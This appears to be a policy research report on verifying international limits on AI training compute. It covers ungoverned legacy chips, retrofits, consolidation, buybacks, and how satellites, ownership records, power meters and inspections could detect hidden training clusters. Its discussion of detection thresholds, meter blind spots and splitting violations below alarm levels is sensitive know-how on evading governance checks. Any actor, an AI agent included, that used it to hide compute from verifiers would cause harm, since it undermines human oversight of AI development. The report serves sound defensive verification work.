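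Delay also leaves larger clusters outside the rules. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and stood at 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. That was too small for a 10^27 FLOP training run in 90 days, which needs 367,000 at 35% utilization. By November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and could finish the same run in about a month. A coverage date in mid-2025 would have left no single legacy site able to do the run in 90 days, but any date from now on will leave at least one.

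### Scrapping against resale

The annual survival rate, d, hardly affects forecasts of the whole fleet but strongly affects the legacy amount. After three years, 14.6 million of the original 20 million H100-equivalents remain if d is 0.9, 6.9 million if it is 0.7 and 2.5 million if it is 0.5.

Owners short of electricity have a reason to replace old chips early. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that each generation delivers more computing per watt, so a provider with a fixed power supply can earn several times as much by upgrading. With the same power, B200s supply about 1.5 times as much computing as H100s and 2.7 times as much as A100s.

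But a replaced chip does not necessarily leave the fleet. Princeton CITP compares today's chip market to an earlier one in which new hardware became so cheap that used prices fell until people who could never have afforded new equipment could buy it used. Nvidia has not cut its prices, but Princeton CITP argues that releasing a new generation every 12 to 18 months has a similar effect. If this is right, rapid replacement moves legacy chips from large companies to many smaller owners, who may be harder to find. The verifier would see d fall in the big cloud companies' records while the true d stayed near 0.9.

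If Alpine Macro is right instead, and old chips remain useful where they are, d would also stay high, but the chips would stay with owners who are easier to regulate. On either view of depreciation, the legacy stock is unlikely to disappear quickly unless someone destroys the chips.

The model simplifies by assuming a constant survival rate. Because sales are growing, most legacy chips will be young on the coverage date, so few will fail in the first years and many will retire together later. The model therefore probably overstates early losses if breakdowns are the only cause.

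Even with very fast scrapping, leaked chips remain. At d = 0.5, with G = 2.25 and 5% leakage, 13.8 million H100-equivalents are still ungoverned after three years.

### A moving need

The amount of ungoverned hardware has to be compared with the compute a training run requires, which also changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six). The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's recent runs, at least, seem to have grown more slowly.

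Training runs also cannot outgrow the fleet indefinitely. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power, grow a third faster than the rest, and hold about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would depend on how fast factories could make chips, and their training runs would probably grow more slowly to match.

Better algorithms work in the other direction, cutting the compute needed for a given capability by an estimated factor of three each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that this progress could speed up if AI systems take over the research, because the work is mostly intellectual labor and its results can be used immediately in the next training run.

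The table shows how many 90-day runs the ungoverned stock could supply at once under different assumptions about how many processors each run needs. It uses G = 2.25, d = 0.9, 5% leakage, 20 million H100-equivalents on the coverage date, and an initial need of 367,000 H100-equivalents per run.

| What the operator wants | Yearly change in the need | Coverage date | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
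|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier run, on the trend since 2020 | × 5 | 54 | 11 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| A frontier run that grows with the fleet | × 2.25 | 54 | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| A run of 10^27 FLOP | none | 54 | 53 | 56 | 69 |
| The capability that took 10^27 FLOP on the coverage date | ÷ 3 | 54 | 158 | 501 | 1,860 |

Which row matters depends on the purpose of the rule. If a verifier wants to stop a hidden project from overtaking the best open models, the first two rows apply, and the verifier's task gets easier over time. In the second row, the ungoverned share is the right statistic because a run that always takes the same fraction of the fleet becomes proportionally harder to supply as that share falls. Scher and Thiergart note that whoever has the most compute will probably keep the most capable systems, so a rule about the highest capabilities at a given time could concentrate on the largest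 users.

The last row applies to rules against a fixed danger, such as a model that can help someone build a biological weapon. For these rules, the verifier's position gets worse every year even without leakage (e = 0). After three years, the surviving legacy hardware could supply about 1,070 such training runs, 20 times as many as at the start.

A treaty that froze open training would make the first two rows irrelevant, since the frontier would no longer move. The need would stay close to the third row if the treaty also stopped research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, and would drift toward the last row if it did not.

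### Bringing legacy chips under the rules

Governments could also bring old chips under the rules after the coverage date. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists the need to replace or retrofit legacy hardware among the main challenges for on-chip governance, and notes that it becomes harder as manufacturers produce more. If a program governs a fraction r of the surviving legacy hardware, the ungoverned amount becomes

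A = S × [(1 − r) × d^t + e × (G^t − d^t)]

The next table gives the result three years after the coverage date, again with S = 20 million, G = 2.25 and d = 0.9. The value r = 71% is the share of the world's AI computing power that the five largest owners hold. The last row applies the 98.5% tracking goal of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, to both old and new chips.

| Legacy hardware governed (r) | Leakage (e) | Legacy chips left outside (millions of H100-equivalents) | Leaked chips | Total | Simultaneous runs of 10^27 FLOP |
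|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14.6 | 10.7 | 25.2 | 69 |
| 71% | 5% | 4.2 | 10.7 | 14.9 | 41 |
| 90% | 5% | 1.5 | 10.7 | 12.1 | 33 |
| 71% | 1% | 4.2 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 17 |
| 90% | 1% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 9 |

Covering the five largest owners would remove 10.4 million H100-equivalents, more than any other single step here except cutting leakage to almost nothing. Raising r from 71% to 90% would add much less than cutting leakage from 5% to 1%. A 98.5% coverage goal leaves out 300,000 H100-equivalents on the coverage date and 3.4 million three years later, because the fleet is much larger by then.

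Scher and Thiergart estimate how long many of the possible measures would take to design and introduce. They have low confidence in most of the figures and assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, so the measures would take longer under ordinary political conditions.

| Measure | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | under 1 year |
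| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data center | under 2 years |
| Limits on network speed between groups of chips | under 2 years |
| Sensors for power use and network traffic | 1 to 3 years |
| Operating licenses in the firmware of current chips | 1 to 3 years |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| New accelerators with strong security throughout the fleet | 2 to 5 years |

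These estimates date from November 2024. Progress since then seems slight, because Ansari found no functional prototypes of on-chip metering in 2026. As a rough check on the last row, the model implies that new chips would make up 90% of the fleet 1.8 years after the coverage date at G = 3.3, 2.5 years after it at G = 2.25 and 4.5 years after it at G = 1.5. Waiting for old chips to become a small minority could therefore take up most of the two to five years, before counting any time for design.

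#### Retrofits

The most ambitious retrofit is a small secure processor that sits beside the accelerator, inside an enclosure that destroys the accelerator if opened. Researchers call the general design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could count operations, check the chip's memory against a declared workload, or control which other chips it exchanges data with. Scher and Thiergart expect a simple version that reports only location to take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. They estimate two to five years for the full design, so the figure in the table may be optimistic.

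A retrofit can be ready sooner than new accelerators because the added processor can be much simpler and doesn't need to be fast. Manufacturers could also attach it to new chips between fabrication and shipping. This could help more than retrofitting chips already in use, because moving the coverage date one year earlier would cut the legacy stock by more than half at G = 2.25.

The number of chips to retrofit is a problem. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, they thought the world probably had a few million high-performance AI chips and that mass-producing sensors for them could take many months or a couple of years. Roughly 7 million H100-class and Blackwell chips had been sold by October 2025, and at eight chips to a server, they would need about 870,000 enclosures. Nobody has built the device, so any price is a guess. If it cost $1,000 per chip with installation, retrofitting these chips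 would cost about $7 billion, or 3% of their original price of roughly $210 billion.

Network taps and power sensors are less intrusive. A tap copies the data that passes between accelerators so the verifier can compare it with the declared workload. Baker and colleagues think such off-chip devices could be the best way to adapt existing hardware, because the devices do not rely on the chip's own security. But the strongest taps need redesigned hardware next to the chip, and the analysis needs small clusters that both governments trust. Power sensors also need trusted clusters, and the sensors must be manufactured and installed.

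Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could use readings such as power use to distinguish training from generation if a state tried to mislead it. To improve on this, they propose that inspectors read the code once, record the pattern of readings that an approved workload produces, and investigate when later readings differ from it. Comparing a site's power use with the total expected from its chips is harder where old and new chips run side by side, which will be common in a fleet growing this fast.

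#### Slower networks

One measure would have operators divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 accelerators, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The chips and their enclosures would stay the same. A group could still serve customers, because generated text takes up little bandwidth, but it could hardly take part in a large training run, where groups have to exchange gradients. Inspectors could check the cabling in person or by camera without seeing any code.

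Scher and Thiergart work through an example with a limit of 125 kilobytes per second in each direction. Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much communication between groups as generation does. They think that known methods for training over slow networks might together cut this by a factor of 10,000, so training would still need about 150 times as much as generation. But loading a model with 405 billion weights under the limit would take 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow fast transfers at set times, perhaps every 48 hours.

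The limit would also rule out most generation of images and video, and it might need to become stricter as training methods improve. More seriously, a slow network would make old chips mostly useless for computing gradients, but an operator could still use them without restriction to generate training data, which could account for half or more of a run's FLOP. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the limits may fail if this kind of computation comes to dominate training.

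#### Moving chips into monitored sites

Consolidation needs the least new technology. Owners would declare their accelerators and move them into a limited number of data centers, where inspectors would count them and cameras would record any removals. The owners would retain ownership of the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues expect that tamper-resistant mechanisms could later reduce the number of inspections.

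Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments act before any agreement exists. Governments could offer tax incentives or help with infrastructure to universities and small companies that place their chips in large data centers, or build cheap shared facilities so that these groups need not own accelerators. Registering resales would also help. These steps would mainly affect the 29% of computing power not held by the five largest owners.

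Owners with something to hide will not declare their chips, and retrofits share this weakness. Scher and Thiergart regard declaration and retrofits as less reliable than controls on new production. Those controls can start at fewer than 20 fabrication plants, whereas a search for existing chips has to combine self-reporting, intelligence work and whistleblowers. In the model, r measures only what the program reaches, and the remaining legacy hardware is more likely than average to belong to a cheater.

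Consolidation could also backfire if an agreement collapsed. Scattered chips are hard to use for training, but if a program had already gathered them into large, well-connected buildings, a government would have much less work to do before it could train on them. Slow networks between groups of chips would reduce this risk, though a government that left the agreement could replace the cables. Scher and Thiergart also advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, where foreign inspectors would be least welcome.

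#### Buying chips back

A government could buy old accelerators from their owners and destroy them. At Epoch AI's estimated prices when new, all the A100s and A800s sold since 2022 would cost about $12 billion, and their H100-class successors about $111 billion. At those prices, buying the older chips would remove less computing power per dollar, because they cost about $38,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $25,000 for an H100 and about $15,000 for a B200. Used prices should be lower, especially just after a new generation goes on sale, if Princeton CITP is right about the market.

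In 2026, a buy-back might not tempt owners even if it offered the chips' original price. Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 is up to $15 billion per year, and the two sites held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the rent covered all of them, it would come to as much as $27,000 per H100-equivalent per year, more than an H100 costs to buy. Epoch AI thinks the deal may include a large premium, but a buy-back would still be competing with a very strong rental market.

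In a voluntary buyback, companies would sell their worn-out chips, while an operator planning a secret training run would keep its hardware. The program's main benefit would probably be keeping chips off the used market, and the buyer could achieve this for less money by paying only for chips that owners were about to sell.

#### Replacement

Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need replacing for a verifier to rely on on-chip features. Chipmakers could replace them quickly because the fleet is young. If all new production went to replacing legacy hardware, replacement would take about as long as the fleet normally takes to double: seven months at G = 3.3, ten months at G = 2.25 and about 20 months at G = 1.5. Total computing power would not grow during that time.

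At about $15,500 per H100-equivalent, Blackwell's average price, replacing the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost roughly $310 billion, not counting servers and buildings. Replacing the stock projected for the end of 2026 would cost about $820 billion, most of a year's worldwide spending on AI infrastructure. Owners short of power would want some of the new chips anyway, so a trade-in scheme might only have to pay them to switch earlier than planned. The scheme would also have to destroy the old chips, because if owners could sell them, it would cost nearly as much without shrinking the legacy stock.

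## Would a large ungoverned cluster be noticed?

An operator training on ungoverned hardware needs a building with enough power and cooling, and a verifier may notice the building. The chance of that depends mostly on the building's size. If the owner makes no effort to hide the site, it seems likely to be noticed above about 10 megawatts and missed below that. Ten megawatts is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs several times that much power, and a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs about half a megawatt.

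### What a site looks like from above

Nearly all the electricity a processor uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is the main outward difference between a data center and a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what that equipment looks like for sites of three sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must shed about 10 MW of heat, usually through rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Its computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out.

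| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | Mostly yes |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units; the site fits in a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings | No |

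The 10 MW threshold comes from a single study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. A program for classifying data centers, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could be well below 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than public researchers.

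But recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a country. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, but it often needs a permit or another document to get a precise address first. Its *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the group warns that news reports and databases will miss some sites entirely, and that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. 100 MW is ten times Clymer's threshold. A government could search far more thoroughly, but it would also face false alarms. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large buildings would give inspectors 1,000 false leads to check.

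Scher and Thiergart add that satellite images probably cannot distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones. Infrared images might show which sites are running, because a working data center stays within a narrow temperature range all day. Somebody would have to visit a site to learn what it is for. Visits are feasible for large sites, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, though this is probably an undercount. The same researchers estimated 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

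### Electricity records and deliberate hiding

A verifier could also check electricity records. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while the demand of most commercial buildings rises and falls with the working day. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A steady 10 MW load is therefore a reason to look at a site, but it does not show what the site is used for. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation, and the records leave out sites that generate their own power.

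Other methods are less useful for a broad search. Accelerators exchange gradients over the cluster's internal network during training, so monitoring outside traffic would reveal little of this exchange. Vibration sensors can help confirm a suspicion about a particular site, even an underground one, but only from nearby.

A site is harder to notice if its owner hides it on purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain. A site in that range could be large enough for a whole run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which needs 36,700 H100-equivalents, but not for a run of 10^27 FLOP in the same time, which needs 367,000.

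### Older chips need bigger sites

Koopmanschap and Barten assume one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which is too low for most ungoverned hardware. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity. The table therefore doubles the chips' maximum power, though this factor is only a guess for gaming cards and CPUs. The table also assumes 90 days of training at 35% utilization.

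| Processor | Site power per H100-equivalent (watts) | H100-equivalents in a 10 MW site | Training in 90 days at 10 MW (FLOP) | Site power for a 10^26 FLOP run (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 950 | 10,500 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 35 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,400 | 7,100 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 51 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2,540 | 3,900 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 93 |
| RTX 4090 | 2,700 | 3,700 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 99 |
| Xeon 6980P | 3,800 | 2,600 | 7 × 10^24 | 139 |
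| RTX 3060 | 6,600 | 1,500 | 4 × 10^24 | 242 |

An operator limited to A100s or gaming cards would need a site of nearly 100 MW for a 10^26 run. Koopmanschap and Barten give about the same power figure for 100,000 H100-equivalents, which they think would be difficult to hide. The hardware least likely ever to have a governance mechanism is therefore also the easiest to notice in large quantities.

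Newer chips are harder to find because they use less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of computing equipment, or about 1,190 watts per H100-equivalent. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 440 watts per H100-equivalent. A verifier who could find every site above a fixed number of megawatts would miss 2.7 times as much computing per site with the later mix of chips. Most of those later chips would carry a mechanism if a coverage date came before them.

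Smaller violations would be near or below the threshold for detection. To exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP by a fifth, an operator needs about 7,300 ungoverned H100-equivalents, which would draw about 10 MW if the chips were H100s and 19 MW if they were A100s. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs half a megawatt of H100s or one megawatt of RTX 4090s, far too little for satellites to pick out. Generating training data does not require a single large site.

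Verification also gets harder over time. A 10 MW site full of H100s could do about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then in about eighteen months, 90 days of training at the same site could match a run that takes 10^26 FLOP now. Satellite searches work quite well for enforcing a limit of 10^27 FLOP on training runs, but they work for a limit of 10^26 only against operators who do little to hide, and they hardly help with a limit of 10^24.

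### What ownership records rule out

A verifier can also look for a hidden cluster by tracing who has the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat the other 4.5 million as the pool from which somebody could have built a hidden cluster. They expect that further work could reduce the untraced total to roughly a million, which they take as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

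The bound is almost useless as a limit on a single site, because a million H100-equivalents is nearly as much as Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. A site that size would draw about 1.4 gigawatts if it used H100s, and satellites would reveal it even if records didn't. The bound is more useful as a limit on the total across all hidden sites, which satellites can't measure, but it still leaves room for large training runs. A million H100-equivalents could supply 27 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, or nearly three of 10^27. Epoch AI has traced 78% of the stock, but a verifier would have to trace 98.2% to bring the untraced total below what one 10^27 run needs, and 99.8% for a 10^26 run.

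The figure of a million is also uncertain, because it is a small difference between two large estimates. If chipmakers had sold 5% more than Epoch AI thinks, the untraced total would double. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were probably not yet running at the end of 2025, and sales records don't show whether a chip is waiting to be installed or is in a secret cluster. The ownership data end in 2025, so they probably cover less than half of the current stock, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* warns that coverage is weaker before 2023.

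The bound also assumes that no known owner hides its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, not use, and Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the total to particular large facilities when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote. For most of the traced chips, a verifier would know the owner but not the building, so a large company or a state could assemble a hidden cluster from chips in the traced column. The count also excludes gaming cards. The RTX 4090s and 5090s would add about a million H100-equivalents, and nobody keeps a register of them.

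### People who would know

A large hidden run needs people to build the site, maintain it and train the model, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names on the GPT-4 paper, 529 on the Llama 3 paper and 1,254 on the Gemini paper. These lists probably leave out construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers.

Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that informants be paid, as they are by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for inspecting suspected sites. Its members may demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state has no right to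 refuse. No member has ever used this power.

A government could, however, limit a secret project to a small group that it watches closely, and Baker and colleagues expect the number of people needed to fall as AI systems take over engineering work. Small experiments may need nobody beyond the researchers. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A verifier might still catch the final run, which needs thousands of times more hardware.

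### Ungoverned processors at a declared site

Inspectors also need to know which other processors are at the sites where they already check governed accelerators. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers but also has 22,800 undeclared A100s there, enough to exceed a 10^26 limit by a fifth in 90 days. The A100s would fill about 2,850 servers, or 19% of all servers at the site. An inspector who opened 20 servers at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one with A100s. The inventory would have to list every kind of processor, because a list of only data-center accelerators would omit gaming cards.

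Random checks work only in rooms that inspectors can enter. Baker and colleagues recommend borrowing a practice from nuclear inspectors, who compare a plant's design with the actual building, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms. Cameras could record chips arriving or leaving between visits. Baker and colleagues class both measures as supplements because neither could complete any of the verifier's main tasks alone.

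Whole-site electricity meters are cheap and would catch some of what inspectors miss. The 100,000 declared H100s would draw about 140 MW with their overhead, and the undeclared A100s would add about 19 MW, or 13%. To notice the difference, the verifier would need a precise enough prediction of what the site would draw with only its declared chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a site meter also records the power used by cooling, CPUs and network equipment, which the verifier must estimate and subtract. If the prediction were accurate to within 10%, undeclared A100s worth about 5,500 H100-equivalents could go unnoticed. Meters on individual servers would reduce the error but require far more equipment.

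#### How much a power meter can establish

A site may also have legacy accelerators that its operator has declared but that carry no mechanism. The verifier knows that they exist and must work out how much computing they do. In principle a power meter could help, because every operation uses energy:

E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E_0

Here E is the total energy, C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy each kind uses per operation, and E_0 is the overhead. The meter measures only E. The energy per operation varies with the work and the chip's settings, so very different amounts of computation can produce the same reading.

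*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia A100s to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter could not rule out. The result is a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. The worst case is 1.16, which is above 1 because chips are faster in some formats than in others. That figure probably overstates the danger, because it allows for very low-energy arithmetic that would be useless for training. But in one test, hidden work used 0.41 of a chip's capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used.

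If the 0.41 figure held for a declared site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a meter alone could not rule out about 3 × 10^26 hidden operations over 90 days, three times the size of a 10^26-operation run. Kimpson and colleagues did not test a whole site, where the overhead is larger and less certain.

The bound falls to 0.059 if the verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware and can observe the chip's clock speed. This figure also assumes that the hidden work resembles two AI workloads that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and that the chip was never cold and idle. At the same site, a bound of 0.059 would still leave room for about 5 × 10^25 operations. Nobody has a deployable way to observe the clock speed from outside, and without one the bound stays near 1 even if the verifier reruns the work.

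Meters seem more useful for recognizing training than for counting operations. In large-scale training, accelerators alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, so their power draw rises and falls. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter at the facility's power supply and wrote a program to follow this rhythm as it drifts. The program detected at least 96% of training runs at sites whose operators claimed only to serve customers, with a 1% false alarm rate. Of the eight ways they tried to hide the rhythm, only one worked, and the program still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. That method also required 93 to 267% more compute in small-scale training. Classifiers that read a chip's own counters were 98.2% accurate in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, but only 43 to 87% accurate on the hardest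 workloads when someone disguised them.

These results are encouraging for checking sites that claim to do no large-scale training, but the power data were synthetic. The main job accounted for nine tenths of the simulated site's peak AI power, so the simulation does not show that a meter would detect a small group of old accelerators beside a much larger declared workload. Generation lacks the regular power cycle of training, and other equipment with a regular cycle can trigger false alarms.

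### Small violations that add up

Each check misses activity below a certain size, and an operator might stay below that size in several places at once. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP, and a verifier uses one check for undeclared work at declared sites and another for undeclared sites, each of which raises an alarm at 10^26. An operator who does 6 × 10^25 FLOP at each kind of site passes both checks, though the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the limit.

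Baker and colleagues recommend a safety margin that halves the alarm level of each check. This closes the gap, because an operator who passes both checks must then have done less than 10^26 in total. They apply the same halving wherever one task splits into two. In their framework, the search for undeclared computing is one of the verifier's two tasks, and it splits again into known and hidden sites, so the alarm level for each of those checks would have to be a quarter of the limit.

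A quarter of 10^26 FLOP is 2.5 × 10^25, which takes about 9,200 H100-equivalents 90 days. A site with that much computing power would draw 13 MW with H100s, 23 MW with A100s or 9 MW with B200s, which is around the smallest size that satellites reliably reveal. A limit of 10^26 is therefore close to the lowest that a satellite search could support with the full fourfold margin, even if nobody hides anything. With a limit of 10^25, the verifier would have to find sites of about 1 MW.

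The margin must also apply to all of an operator's hidden sites together. Baker and colleagues define a cluster by who controls the chips, regardless of location, so ten small sites controlled by one operator count as one cluster. Satellites show sites one at a time, so the ownership records are more valuable here than their loose bound suggests.

Splitting a violation in two does not always help the operator, because it gives the verifier two chances to detect it. If each check had an independent 30% chance of catching its half, at least one would succeed 51% of the time. The combined chance could be higher or lower than the chance of catching one large violation, depending on how steeply detection improves with size and whether the same trick defeats both checks.

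Lower alarm levels also produce more false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier first ask for an explanation, then inspect the suspicious site more intensively, and then request access that the rules would not normally allow. They would reserve demands to switch off clusters for extreme cases, because a shutdown could be very expensive for an innocent operator.
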